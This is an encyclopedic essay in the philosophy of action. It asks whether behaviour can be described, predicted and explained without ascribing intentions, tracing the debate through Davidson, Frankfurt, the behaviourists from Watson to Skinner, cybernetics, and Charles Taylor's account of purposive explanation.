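# Action, mere event and intention: whether behaviour can be understood without ascribing intentions

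## The difference between doing something and having it happen

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. A person who raises an arm does something. If someone else lifts the arm, or a tickle makes it jerk upward during sleep, it may follow the same path even though the person has done nothing. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953, section 621) asked what is left over when someone raises an arm and we subtract the arm's upward movement.

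The traditional answer is that something mental is left over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held that actions differ from other events because desires, volitions or acts of will cause them. Modern versions replace these with an intention. In *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, Audi says this answer comes most readily but is too simple.

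Wittgenstein seems to have doubted that there is anything to find. In the surrounding paragraphs he considers several candidates and rejects each. It cannot be a wish, because someone who raises an arm has not wished that it might go up. It cannot be an effort, because people usually raise their arms without trying to. As for feelings in the muscles and joints, he invites the reader to move an arm with eyes shut and then to believe that the arm is still and only the feelings are there. He offers contrasts instead. People have to wait for a pounding heart to calm down, but they do not have to wait for their arms to go up. Someone who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock does not look on at five and see the arm rise. He suggests that the absence of surprise marks voluntary movement.

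Some philosophers go further and reject the subtraction. They object to what Anton Ford and Douglas Lavin call an "additive" or "decompositional" picture, on which an action is a bodily movement that could have occurred anyway plus a separate ingredient that makes it an action. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can name an independent ingredient that, added to being coloured, yields red. Raising an arm might likewise be one way for an arm to rise, with no remainder to isolate. If so, the search for the extra ingredient will fail, and the difference between acting and undergoing must lie elsewhere.

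### The terms

An event is anything that happens, such as a landslide, a hiccup or a handshake. A bodily movement is a change in the body's position, regardless of whether anyone brought it about, or why. An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it or in it. A mere event is an event that is nobody's action. Behaviour is what an organism or system observably does, but some writers use the word for movements and others for actions, and much of the quarrel over behaviourism depends on which they mean.

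An intention is an agent's aim or settled plan to do something. It is more than a wish. A person may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist could clean them, but still stay at home until she intends to go.

Intentionality, the property of being about or directed at something, is different from intention. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a memory of a face is directed at that face, but neither is a plan to do anything. Every intention has intentionality, since whoever intends must intend something, but beliefs, perceptions and fears have it too. Showing that a creature has states directed at the world therefore does not show that it intends anything. Most of the confusion arises because "intentional" is the adjective for both nouns. In "intentional action", it goes with intention.

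### Clear cases and unclear ones

The grammar of a sentence doesn't show whether it reports an action or a mere event. Donald Davidson's *Agency* (1971) gives the examples "I drugged the sentry", "I contracted malaria", "I danced" and "I swooned". All have a person as subject and a verb in the active voice, but only some report actions. Ordinary speech also describes inanimate things as doing something. Place (1973), in *Mentalism and the Explanation of Behaviour*, points out that the stone that breaks the glass and the fire that burns down the house do something, in a perfectly good sense of the word.

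A reflex, such as the kick of the leg when a doctor taps the knee, is a mere event. When one person pushes another, the push is an action, but the pushed person's movement is a mere event. Sneezing is also a mere event, even though we say that a person sneezes. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists coughing, sneezing, blinking and blushing to show that the verb "to do" is an unreliable guide to what counts as an action. The same kind of movement can be a mere event in one case and an action in another, as when a man coughs to warn a friend.

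Habits are harder to classify. Someone who switches off the hall light every night on the way to bed may give it no thought, but most people would still call it an action, since it serves a purpose and the person would leave the switch alone if the light were already off. Idle drumming of the fingers does not even have a purpose. Davidson argues that when people say they did something "for no reason", they mean that they had no further reason beyond wanting to do it. This accounts for the person who drums because he feels like drumming, but it works less well for someone who does not notice he is drumming until a neighbour complains.

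Cases like these have drawn some philosophers to Harry Frankfurt's proposal that an action is a movement the agent guides. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews later versions of this idea, which try to account for automatic and habitual actions without treating psychological states as causes. It finds these versions problematic and argues that Anscombe's approach better captures Frankfurt's other claim, that actions and mere bodily movements are inherently different in kind.

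Frankfurt also supplied the best-known argument against defining action by intention, which the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out in steps. There is a contrast between what a spider does, such as walking towards prey, and what merely happens to it, such as having its legs moved. The same contrast exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in people, intention cannot explain it there either.

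The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. One could doubt that spiders lack intentions. Another lecture, *Mind and Reality*, raises this question and refers its audience to research on spider cognition, and Wittgenstein's example of the natural expression of an intention was a cat stalking a bird. Or one could deny that the contrast is the same in spiders' lives as in people's. The notes *questions about intentional action* (2009) point out that philosophers have wanted theories of different things but used one name for them. The spider's behaviour counts as action if the theory is about whatever an agent guides, but not if it is about what an agent does self-consciously and deliberately. Frankfurt's argument is therefore a serious threat to anyone who defines action in general by intention, but much less of a threat to someone who wants to explain only what people do on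 purpose.

Omissions also challenge the definitions, because they need not involve any movement. Place describes a king who effectively condemns a man to death by withholding mercy. The king has acted even though he sits still. Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions and stretches "bodily movement" to include standing fast. Unintended omissions remain a problem. A neighbour who forgets to water the plants did not intend, under any description, to leave them dry, but the owner will still hold it against her.

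### One event under several descriptions

Davidson's most famous example comes from *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. A man comes home and flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man need have done only one thing, which is described in four ways.

The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. That reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the burglar, about whom he knew nothing. So the action is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light", but unintentional under "alerting the burglar". Whether he intentionally illuminated the room depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether he wanted to see or only to test the bulb.

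Alerting the burglar is nevertheless his action, because it is the same event as his flipping the switch, which he did intentionally. *Agency* generalises this into the criterion that a person is the agent of an event if there is at least one description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. In Davidson's example, a man who means to spill his coffee does so intentionally. If he empties the cup on purpose but thinks it holds tea, he spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still his action. If a companion jiggles his hand, he still spills the coffee, but spilling it is not his action. The criterion also counts mistakes as actions. Nobody can intend to misread a sign, but a person who misreads one is reading it, and he reads it intentionally.

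If an event is an action, it is an action however it is described, but it is intentional only under particular descriptions. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is the man behind the arras. Since there was only one killing, it makes no sense to ask whether it was intentional without specifying a description.

This way of counting faces an objection about timing. The man has flipped the switch before the burglar takes fright, so if flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are one event, that event seems to be both over and not yet over. Place raises this difficulty for another example, Anscombe's man at a pump, and answers it by separating the action from the events that it sets off. On his answer, the man has finished acting once he has flipped the switch, even if it becomes true to say "he alerted the burglar"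 only later. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man who deliberately causes himself to trip. That description covers both the movement that he intended and the involuntary stumble that it caused, so it is unclear exactly what falls "under" it. Davidson replies that "I tripped" and "I tripped myself" report different events, and that the second caused the first. Hornsby prefers to say that there is one action, Mary's flipping of the switch, and that there are several things that Mary did. The choice of wording matters little as long as nobody confuses the action with its descriptions.

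Davidson's criterion uses the notion of intention to pick out actions. He worried that this notion is hardly clearer than that of action, so he looked for a mark of action that did not depend on it. One candidate was what Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, in which we extend a description of what someone did to include the consequences. If a batter hits a ball and it breaks a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did. Descriptions seem to extend this way only for agents, so the effect can serve as a test for them. But the test covers only some cases, and it does not explain what makes the first movement, the swing of the arms or the push of the finger, an action. Davidson gave up the search at that point.

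### Two separate questions

He failed to define action without appealing to intention, but this does not settle whether behaviour can be described, predicted and explained without ascribing intentions. That question should be kept separate from the question of what makes an event an action.

It may be possible to describe and predict behaviour without ascribing intentions, but not to explain it. Davidson borrows A. I. Melden's example of a driver who raises an arm before a turn. An observer who has watched the corner for a week can describe the arm's movement and predict that the next driver will make it too, without mentioning intentions. Saying that the driver is signalling, in the usual sense, already ascribes an intention. To explain why this driver raised his arm, the observer would need to know whether he meant to signal or was waving to a friend, and the regularity at the corner does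 not show which.

Frankfurt's spider suggests that an event can be an action without an intention behind it. Even if that is right, it does not follow that we could deal with people without ascribing intentions to them. When a woman books a dentist's appointment in March for a visit in June, her behaviour may be predictable only to someone who knows what she intends.

Even if we cannot describe, predict and explain behaviour without ascribing intentions, it does not follow that intentions are what make events into actions. Place holds that the everyday vocabulary of believing and wanting exists mainly to explain and predict what people do. One can accept this, and even hold that observers could never replace that vocabulary, and still think that an arm-raising is an action because the agent controls the arm.

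The main positions differ partly because some start from what an agent does and others from what happens. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner hold that a science of behaviour can leave out intentions, and Skinner sorts responses into operants, classes whose members share an effect on the environment. Their critics answer that such a science cannot tell an action from a mere event. Davidson and other defenders of the causal theory hold that an event is an action because the agent's mental states caused it in the right way. G. E. M. Anscombe ties intentional action to the knowledge that agents have, without observing themselves, of what they are doing. Phenomenologists such as Maurice Merleau-Ponty hold that bodily skill is itself directed, without prior thought to guide it. Daniel Dennett treats ascribing beliefs and desires as a strategy for predicting what a system will do, and he allows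 it wherever it predicts well.

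## The behaviourist case for leaving intentions out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes three claims that behaviourists have defended. Methodological behaviourists hold that psychology should study only behaviour. Psychological behaviourists hold that an organism's environment and history explain its behaviour, without any ultimate appeal to mental events. Analytical behaviourists hold that we can translate words such as "believe" and "want" into words for behaviour.

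Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A psychologist might record only what her subjects do and still think their intentions caused it. If environment and history explained behaviour completely, science could drop the word "intend" without ever finding a translation for it. So the dispute over intentions depends mostly on the claim about explanation.

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, John B. Watson (1913) made the prediction and control of behaviour the goal of psychology and called on psychologists to discard all reference to consciousness. He objected that when a psychologist could not reproduce an introspective finding, colleagues blamed his skill at introspection, whereas chemists who cannot reproduce a result blame the apparatus or the chemicals. Watson wanted a psychology of stimulus, response and habit, and he offered his own field study of birds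 as a model. He reared young birds to find out which responses were inherited, and he gained some control over the birds' reactions by using the nest and egg as stimuli. He thought the same approach would work for an educated European, though it would take several lifetimes.

This is a good argument against relying on introspection, but it doesn't rule out intentions. A man's packed suitcase may make it obvious that he intends to leave, without anyone having to introspect.

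### Translating intentions, or dropping them

Gilbert Ryle gave the translation claim its most attractive form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). To call a glass brittle is to say that it would break if something hit it, and Ryle treated many mental words in the same way. For him, to say that a man boasted to a stranger out of vanity is to say that he boasted on meeting the stranger, and that he generally does whatever he thinks will win admiration when he has the chance. It doesn't report an inner event that occurred just before the boast. If intentions are dispositions of this kind, to ascribe one is to say what a person would do in various circumstances, not to report anything inside him. But the paraphrase of vanity uses "thinks", which is itself a mental term, and Roderick Chisholm objected that behavioural paraphrases almost always contain one.

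W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can translate talk of beliefs and intentions into talk of behaviour, but he concluded in *Word and Object* (1960) that strict science should do without such talk. To say what someone intends, we have to put his intention into a sentence of our own. Quine argued that everything people are disposed to say and do is compatible with rival translations of their words, and that no further fact makes one translation correct. A speaker of an unknown language who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past might be talking about rabbits or about attached rabbit parts. If there is no fact about which he means, there is also no fact about exactly what he intends to catch when he chases one. Quine was happy to keep talk of intentions in daily life and excluded it only from the description of what the world is ultimately like. Anyone who doubts his argument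 about translation has little reason to accept that exclusion.

### Movements and acts

Charles Taylor and other critics object that behaviourists study only movements and so leave out actions. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, argues that this gets the history wrong. Watson's examples of behaviour included drawing plans, writing books and building a skyscraper. He assumed that such activities would in theory reduce to movements, but he wanted to understand the activities themselves.

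Edwin Guthrie, another American learning theorist, drew the distinction explicitly. Ayers reports that Guthrie complained that experimenters had confused research meant to predict movements or the secretions of glands with research that recorded only whether an animal reached its goal, however it got there. Guthrie classed pressing a bar as an act, because "it means the outcome of movements which are not specified". He still thought that a theory of learning had to explain the movements, since nerve impulses contract particular muscles and do not "press bars".

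Edward Tolman wanted to keep the word "purpose" as well. In *Instinct and Purpose*, he had already said he was interested in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels". In *Behaviorism and purpose* (1925), which Ayers quotes at length, he defined purpose as the "persistence until character" of behaviour. A rat in a maze, for example, keeps going until it reaches the food. To find out whether the food is its goal, the experimenter changes what lies between them, for instance by moving a barrier, and sees whether the rat adjusts its route and still reaches the food. If it does, we cannot describe what the rat is doing without mentioning the food. Purpose in this sense is a property of the behaviour that anyone can observe. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him with being the first to see that the study of animals requires an experimental treatment of purpose.

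But persistence alone is too weak a test of purpose. Clark Hull's *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937) quotes Albert Weiss's comparison of purposive behaviour with rain. A raindrop may hit a leaf, fall to another leaf, reach the ground and run off along it, and virtually every drop reaches the ocean in the end. We could call this the drop's purpose, but we would only mean that drops generally get there. Weiss meant to deflate talk of purpose in animals too. A behaviourist who wants to keep the word can reply that raindrops don't get better at reaching the sea, as rats do at running mazes. The philosopher R. B. Perry, whom Tolman credited with the idea of an objective definition of purpose, had included this tendency to improve. It makes learning part of purpose, and Skinner built his whole account on learning.

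### The operant

Ayers describes how Skinner divided behaviour into two kinds in 1938. Skinner called behaviour "respondent" when a stimulus elicits it, as when a cinder in the eye makes the lid close. But most of what an adult animal does has no such trigger. He called this behaviour "operant" and classified it by its effects.

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner defines an operant by the property on which reinforcement depends. A reinforcer is any event that makes a response it follows more frequent. If a pigeon gets food whenever its head rises above a certain line, the operant is raising the head to that height. If the pigeon gets food by pecking a disk that closes an electric circuit, the operant is whatever moves the disk.

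Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a lever closes a switch and releases a food pellet. The rat presses first with its left paw, then with its right, and then with its nose. A physiologist would record three movements made by different muscles. But each movement closes the switch, and the pellet depends on nothing else, so all three belong to the same class, or operant. If the left paw stops just short of the lever, the movement is almost identical to the first but falls outside the class. If the experimenter rewires the box so that only the left paw earns food, left-paw pressing becomes the operant. The class does not depend on the rat's anatomy or on anything the rat thinks.

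The history of an action's consequences gives the behaviourist something close to the qualification "under a description". Davidson's man at the light switch keeps flipping switches because doing so has given him light before. Alerting a prowler has never reinforced the habit. An observer who knew this history could choose "turning on the light" over "alerting the prowler" as the relevant description without asking the man what he intended. The match is imperfect, since someone can intend a thing that has never happened to him before.

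The class is also partly the experimenter's choice. Skinner admits that pecking a disk seems sharply defined only because the disk either moves or does not, and that it is as arbitrary a response as stretching the neck to a chosen height.

In the laboratory, experimenters can predict behaviour without ascribing intentions. A pigeon that has learned to stretch its neck for food does not stretch it when it isn't hungry, so an experimenter who wants to see the neck stretched keeps the pigeon hungry, and doesn't need to ask what it wants. If stretching no longer brings food, the behaviour dies out, a process Skinner calls extinction.

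### Past consequences in place of future goals

Skinner thought his account of behaviour still addressed intention. In a 1974 passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4*, he admits that a stimulus-response formula cannot deal with purpose, but claims that "operant behavior is the very field of purpose and intention".

Skinner argues that a goal a man has not yet reached cannot be what moves him now, because a cause must come before its effect. He therefore explains the man's behaviour by the consequences that have followed similar behaviour in the past, rather than by those that are going to follow it. One of his examples is a man walking down the street to post a letter. People walk down streets in the same way for many purposes, so adding "his purpose is to mail a letter" to a physical description of the walk does tell us something more. But on Skinner's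 view it adds a guess about what controls the walk, and nothing about the walk itself. The man's own statement that he is going to post a letter is also a guess. It is usually better than ours, because he has watched himself for longer, but it can be wrong. He may be carrying a letter and may even post it, though what really gets him out of the house is that he has often met someone important to him on that walk.

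The argument about time rules out future goals as causes, but not present intentions. The man's intention to post the letter exists before he reaches the box, so it could cause the walk without the effect coming before the cause. Skinner argued separately against such inner causes, in a 1950 paper that Ayers quotes. If we explain an animal's behaviour by saying that it expects food, we then have to explain the expectation, and we may stop looking for the history that produced both the expectation and the behaviour. This is sound advice about research, but it doesn't show that the expectation plays no part in causing the behaviour, since a cause can itself have causes.

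In his foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), David Palmer considers behaviour that has no history of reinforcement. Someone who has never driven to Boston, for example, does not set off in random directions and get a little closer each time. Skinner's answer, as Palmer gives it, is that people learn early to follow instructions in general. Children are rewarded for turning left when someone says "turn left", and later they can use a new sequence of directions to make a new journey at the first attempt. Similarly, the woman who books a dentist's appointment in March for June has relied on calendars and receptionists before. Skinner did not claim to have demonstrated this in the laboratory but called it interpretation. He compared it with geophysics, in which researchers use laws from the laboratory to explain a part of the earth that they cannot reach. The comparison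 is fair only if a pupil's instruction-following and an adult's long-range planning obey the same laws as the pigeon's pecking, which is the point in dispute.

The comparison with natural selection is stronger. Skinner writes that a spider builds a web because similar behaviour by earlier spiders caught food and those spiders survived, not because the web will catch food. Just as mutations vary and the environment selects some of them, an animal's responses vary and their consequences make some more frequent. Skinner hoped to explain why behaviour looks purposeful without assuming a purpose, much as Darwin explained why wings look designed without assuming a designer. Since environments change faster than species do, an animal that can learn from consequences has an advantage over one that inherits all its responses.

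Both processes can go wrong, as one of Skinner's experiments shows. He describes giving a pigeon a little food every fifteen seconds, whatever the bird is doing. If it happens to be turning to one side when the food arrives, it becomes more likely to turn again, and so more likely to be turning when the next food arrives. Birds fed this way have ended up hopping from foot to foot, bowing or strutting, although none of this affects the food. Skinner calls this behaviour superstitious. The example shows that by "because of its consequences" he means only that the food came after the behaviour. The bird does not have to produce the food or understand how it arrives.

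### Purpose as correction of error

A history of reinforcement is one substitute for a future goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked for another in the way some machines correct themselves. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

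"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its running is not purposeful because there is no final condition it is heading for. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and its goal produces a correction that reduces the gap. For example, if a target-seeking torpedo drifts to the left of a ship, signals from the ship make it turn right.

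The account also helps explain some failures. If its corrections are too strong, a machine overshoots its target, swings back too far and misses by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

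A torpedo can steer towards a ship by feedback without ever having hit one, so feedback can explain first attempts, which Skinner had trouble explaining. But feedback has difficulty explaining the pursuit of goals that do not exist. A man can grope in a drawer for matches that are not there, and absent matches send no signals to guide him. Skinner can at least say that searching similar drawers has produced matches before.

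Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions. He noted that a still object surrounded by moving ones changes its relation to its surroundings, so by the 1943 definition it exhibits behaviour. He also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say that the torpedo's goal is the ship, and not the silence after the explosion, because we know what torpedoes are for. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, protested that he objected to almost everything in their paper. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) accepts many of his objections but argues that he misunderstood feedback.

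His doubt about goals is the serious one, and the 1943 essay gives grounds for it. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we decide to drink, they say, we select the drinking, and the muscle movements follow. So they explain purpose by appealing to the experience of deciding, which is very close to the experience of intending. In a rejoinder, Taylor himself defined purpose in terms of the agent's desire for a goal and belief about how to reach it.

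### A line between act and reflex

Behaviourists can replace the appeal to intention with a test of whether behaviour changes when its consequences change. If smoke makes a man cough, he will go on coughing whether or not anyone turns round, so the cough is a reflex. If he coughs to warn his friends, he will sooner or later stop once they no longer take any notice, which makes that cough an operant.

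The test does not always match ordinary judgement. Consequences have shaped the spider's web-building over many generations, but the test groups it with reflexes unless consequences also change it within the spider's own lifetime. Frankfurt counted a spider's walking as something the spider does, regardless of how it acquired the ability.

The test is also slow. Skinner reports that a pigeon whose pecking has earned food only now and then may peck as many as 10,000 more times after the food stops. An observer who watched the first thousand of these pecks might well conclude that consequences made no difference to the bird. Later experimenters found a faster method, making the food unattractive. But even a fast test applies to a kind of behaviour over many occasions, so the behaviourist can't classify a single cough without knowing what coughs of that kind have led to before.

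## The argument that behaviourism cannot tell actions from events

The behaviourist's test needs many coughs before it can classify one. Several critics in the 1950s and 1960s thought the trouble went deeper, and that nobody who refuses to ascribe intentions can tell actions from mere events at all. No single critic gave the whole argument, but their separate points fit together like this:

1. Descriptions of movements do not tell us which action someone performed, or whether there was an action at all.
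2. Descriptions of effects do not tell us either, because an effect can come about by accident and an action can fail to have its effect.
3. We cannot fall back on dispositions to behave, because what people are disposed to do depends on their beliefs and desires together, and we cannot define either without the other.
4. Behaviour is action when it occurs because the agent takes it to be required for a goal, and to say this is to ascribe an intention.
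5. Behaviourists who seem to manage without intentions have smuggled them in under the words "stimulus" and "response".

So, the critics conclude, behaviourists cannot tell actions from mere events unless they ascribe intentions.

This argument works by elimination, so it fails if the critics overlooked another way of picking out actions. Its steps also apply to different behaviourists. Skinner never tried to translate "believe" into words for behaviour, so the objection that such a translation is circular does not apply to him.

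### Posting a letter

In a 1953 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism*, D. W. Hamlyn argues that no fixed criteria could settle which series of movements makes up posting a letter. People post letters with either hand, from a car window, or by holding up a child who drops the letter in. Hamlyn says we have learned to interpret a varying range of movements as meeting a rough standard.

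The same movement can also belong to different actions. At a meeting, one person may raise an arm to vote, another to stretch and a third to signal to someone at the back. A film of their arms might show no difference. McGinn adds in *Behavior* that people can behave greedily or thoughtfully through many different movements. He thinks a paralysed person could behave loyally without moving, just by making the right decisions.

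Hamlyn drew the stronger conclusion that we should not talk of movements and activity in the same context, because the laws of movement belong in principle to physics. That does not follow. People can pay a ten-pound bill with many combinations of notes and coins, and listing them would not explain what paying is, but each payment still consists of handing over some notes and coins. Likewise, each posting of a letter may consist of nothing more than movements in suitable surroundings.

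The weaker point is enough to rule out defining actions by muscle movements, but few behaviourists relied on such definitions. Tolman studied what he called "molar" behaviour, such as kicking a ball, and thought the flexing of single muscles was too small a unit. Guthrie and Skinner grouped responses by their effect.

### The accidental press and the locked door

Grouping behaviour by its effect also has problems. Suppose a rat in Skinner's box rears up against the wall, loses its footing and falls on the lever. The switch closes and a pellet drops, so the fall belongs to the same class as a press with the paw, although the fall was something that happened to the rat, not something it did. If a man pushes a locked door, the door stays shut, so he has not produced the effect that defines opening a door, but pushing it was still something he did.

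We could define the man's response by a smaller effect, such as pressure on the door. This definition would cover his push at the locked door, but it would also cover a man stumbling against it.

Skinner has a better answer, which explains both cases by their history without mentioning intentions. Food makes a rat press the lever more often, but it does not make the rat lose its footing more often, so the consequences of falls do not control them. If a rat learned to drop onto the lever whenever it was hungry, Skinner would count the drop as an operant, and most people would agree that the rat was now doing it. The man pushes the locked door because pushing has opened doors before, and he will stop trying if this one never opens.

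This works well for kinds of behaviour but less well for a single occasion. A rat that has earned a thousand pellets by pressing a lever may slip while reaching for it and land on it. The history and the effect are the same as they would be for an ordinary press. To show that this movement was a fall, the behaviourist has to look at what caused it this time, which is not in the record of past pellets.

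The problem is worse with people, because one person may have several relevant histories. A night watchman pushes doors too, and he is satisfied when they stay shut. Suppose he has left his coat in an office and pushes the office door. He may be checking the lock or trying to get in. Both kinds of push have been rewarded before, and his uniform and the hour are the same either way. Because the door is locked, we can't see whether he would have fetched the coat or reported the lock if it had opened.

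Hamlyn also doubted that reinforcement explains even the ordinary press. In a later paper, *Conditioning and Behavior*, which Ayers discusses, he says that the rat keeps pressing because it wants food and sees that pressing produces it. He argues that "conditioned" explains nothing if it means only that the response has become more probable. This is too harsh, because when Skinner says that food reinforced the pressing, he picks out one of the many things that followed it, and an experiment could show that he picked the wrong one. Ayers thinks critics like Hamlyn have partly misunderstood what behaviourists set out to explain, and that explanations by history and by intention suit different questions. History may explain why rats press more in one box than in another, but it is less useful for telling what the watchman is trying to do.

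### The umbrella

Other behaviourists tried to define mental states in terms of dispositions to behave. Carl Hempel proposed that "Paul has a toothache" abbreviates a set of statements about what Paul does, such as that he weeps and that he utters the words "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is the matter. But Paul will utter those words only if he wants to tell the truth and understands the question. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each argued that all such definitions face this problem.

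In the usual example, we define Anna's belief that it may rain as a disposition to take an umbrella. But if Anna enjoys getting wet, she will have the belief and leave the umbrella at home. So we add the condition that she will take it if she wants to stay dry. We then have to define wanting to stay dry, and the natural definition is a disposition to take an umbrella if she believes it may rain. Each definition now depends on the other. Nor can we infer her belief and desire from her behaviour alone. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she may want to stay dry and expect sunshine, or she may expect rain and want to get wet.

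Adding more behaviour to the definition does not help, because each addition depends on further beliefs and desires. Hilary Putnam gave an extreme example in 1963, when he imagined people who suppress every sign of pain for ideological reasons. A behaviourist can account for paralysis by saying that a paralysed person would move if he were able to, and then listing the physical causes of paralysis, but he cannot treat an effort of will the same way without mentioning the mind again.

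Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can nevertheless escape the circle. They can use what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, which David Lewis applied to mental states in 1972. Instead of defining belief and desire one after the other, we define them together and replace both words with variables. Schlosser's example is pain, but the method also works for the umbrella. Anna believes that it may rain if and only if

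∃x₁∃x₂ (dark clouds tend to cause x₁, memories of being soaked tend to cause x₂, x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause taking an umbrella, and Anna is in x₁).

The symbol ∃ stands for "there is". The sentence means that there are two inner states with these causes and this joint effect, and that Anna is in the first of them. The words "believe" and "want" no longer appear. "Memories" is still a mental word, so a full version would have to replace it in the same way, and would also need a much longer list of causes and effects to rule out other states that happen to fit.

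Philosophers usually allow this solution to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, but not to behaviourists, who are not supposed to mention inner states. Schlosser replies that every behavioural disposition has a causal basis, just as a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, and that behaviourists may refer to these bases. He still rejects behaviourism for other reasons, including one about the contents of desires and intentions.

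The repair removes the circularity, but it does not help anyone who wants to leave intentions out. It defines believing and wanting, and we could define intending in the same way, so anyone who uses it still ascribes mental states, only more respectably. Skinner would have found it of little use, since he thought inner states were irrelevant to predicting and controlling behaviour.

The phrase "taking an umbrella" is also ambiguous. If it stands for a bodily movement, Hamlyn's point applies, and if it stands for an action, the definition assumes the distinction we were trying to draw. The behaviourist could instead describe the outcome by its effect, as an umbrella leaving the house with Anna. That description also fits the case in which the handle catches on her coat and she drags the umbrella out unawares, but the causal part of the definition can rule this case out, because x₁ and x₂ did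 not cause the handle to catch.

### Charles Taylor's law

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who attacked the 1943 essay on feedback) wanted to say exactly what it means to explain behaviour by a purpose. Let G be the goal, B the behaviour and S the situation just before it. A stimulus-response law has the form "whenever S occurs, B follows". In Taylor's form of law, B occurs because S is a situation in which B is required for G.

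Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, gives the example of an animal whose goal is eating, which will kill when killing will get it food and climb when climbing will. The killing and the climbing may share no movements, and different stimuli may set them off. They belong together because each will get the animal food in the situation where it occurs. That climbing will get it food is a fact about its present situation, so Taylor's law does not require a future meal to cause anything, and it avoids Skinner's objection about time.

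Taylor insists that such laws are causal and testable. He denies only that they are mechanistic, because they refer to a goal. The obvious test is to change what the goal requires and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Tolman did when he moved the barriers in a maze.

Ayers explains that Taylor distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of explanation by purpose. Ayers's example is a man who takes a banana from a basket that also holds an apple and an orange. If his purpose is to get something to eat, this only partly explains why he takes the banana, since the other fruit would do as well. If he has agreed not to eat any more apples and oranges, and reaches in for a banana to eat, his purpose explains the choice. Taylor thinks the stronger form suits people and animals best.

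For people, he adds that B must be required for G "in the view of the agent". The addition is needed to cover the man at the locked door, who pushes because he thinks pushing will get him in, although it will not.

Behaviourists assumed that a purpose would have to be a further cause hidden behind the observable ones, and they objected that nobody could check whether it was there. Taylor thinks they were misled by the idea that whatever is mental is unobservable. He holds that the intention is part of what the action is, not a separate event that comes before it. "He is reaching for a banana to eat" describes what a man is doing, and anyone in the room can often see it. A. I. Melden used a related idea to conclude that intentions cannot cause actions.

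But how we describe an action does not settle whether the intention is separate from it. A mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, but the foot is not part of the mark. Taylor may be right that we cannot call the movement "reaching for a banana" without mentioning an aim, but the aim may still be a distinct state that caused the movement.

Mellor argued in a three-page note, *Two Fallacies in Charles Taylor's Explanation of Behaviour* (1968), that Taylor's reasoning contained two logical errors. Holborow replied in the same journal with *Mellor's Mistakes about Taylor's The Explanation of Behaviour* (1970). Other critics raised broader objections to Taylor's contrast between purposive behaviour and behaviour that scientists can explain without purposes.

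Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism*, uses Taylor's analysis to defend Skinner. He argues that the analysis gives limited support to Skinner's claim that operant behaviour is the field of purpose, and that it undercuts Taylor's assertion that all behaviourists share a mechanistic outlook. Operants come close to fitting Taylor's law. A knee jerks when a hammer hits the right spot, whatever the result, but a trained rat presses the lever because, in its box, it must press to get food. If the experimenter rewires the box, the rat comes to press in whatever way now works.

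Operant behaviour fits Taylor's law imperfectly, because it depends on what the goal has required in the past, whereas the law is about what the goal requires now. The rat may therefore take many trials to change its behaviour. Taylor thinks that behaviourists cannot explain insight and improvisation, in which an animal or person meets a new situation with a new response.

Sedgwick (1966), in *Behaviour and Action*, raises the more awkward objection that Taylor hardly discusses devices that are both causally determined and capable of flexible, goal-directed action. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, had already built such devices. If Taylor's "intentionality" means only that behaviour is directed at a goal, Sedgwick says, an automatic washing machine has it. If it means more, Taylor doesn't make clear what else it involves, and Sedgwick suspects "some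 kind of mental splodge".

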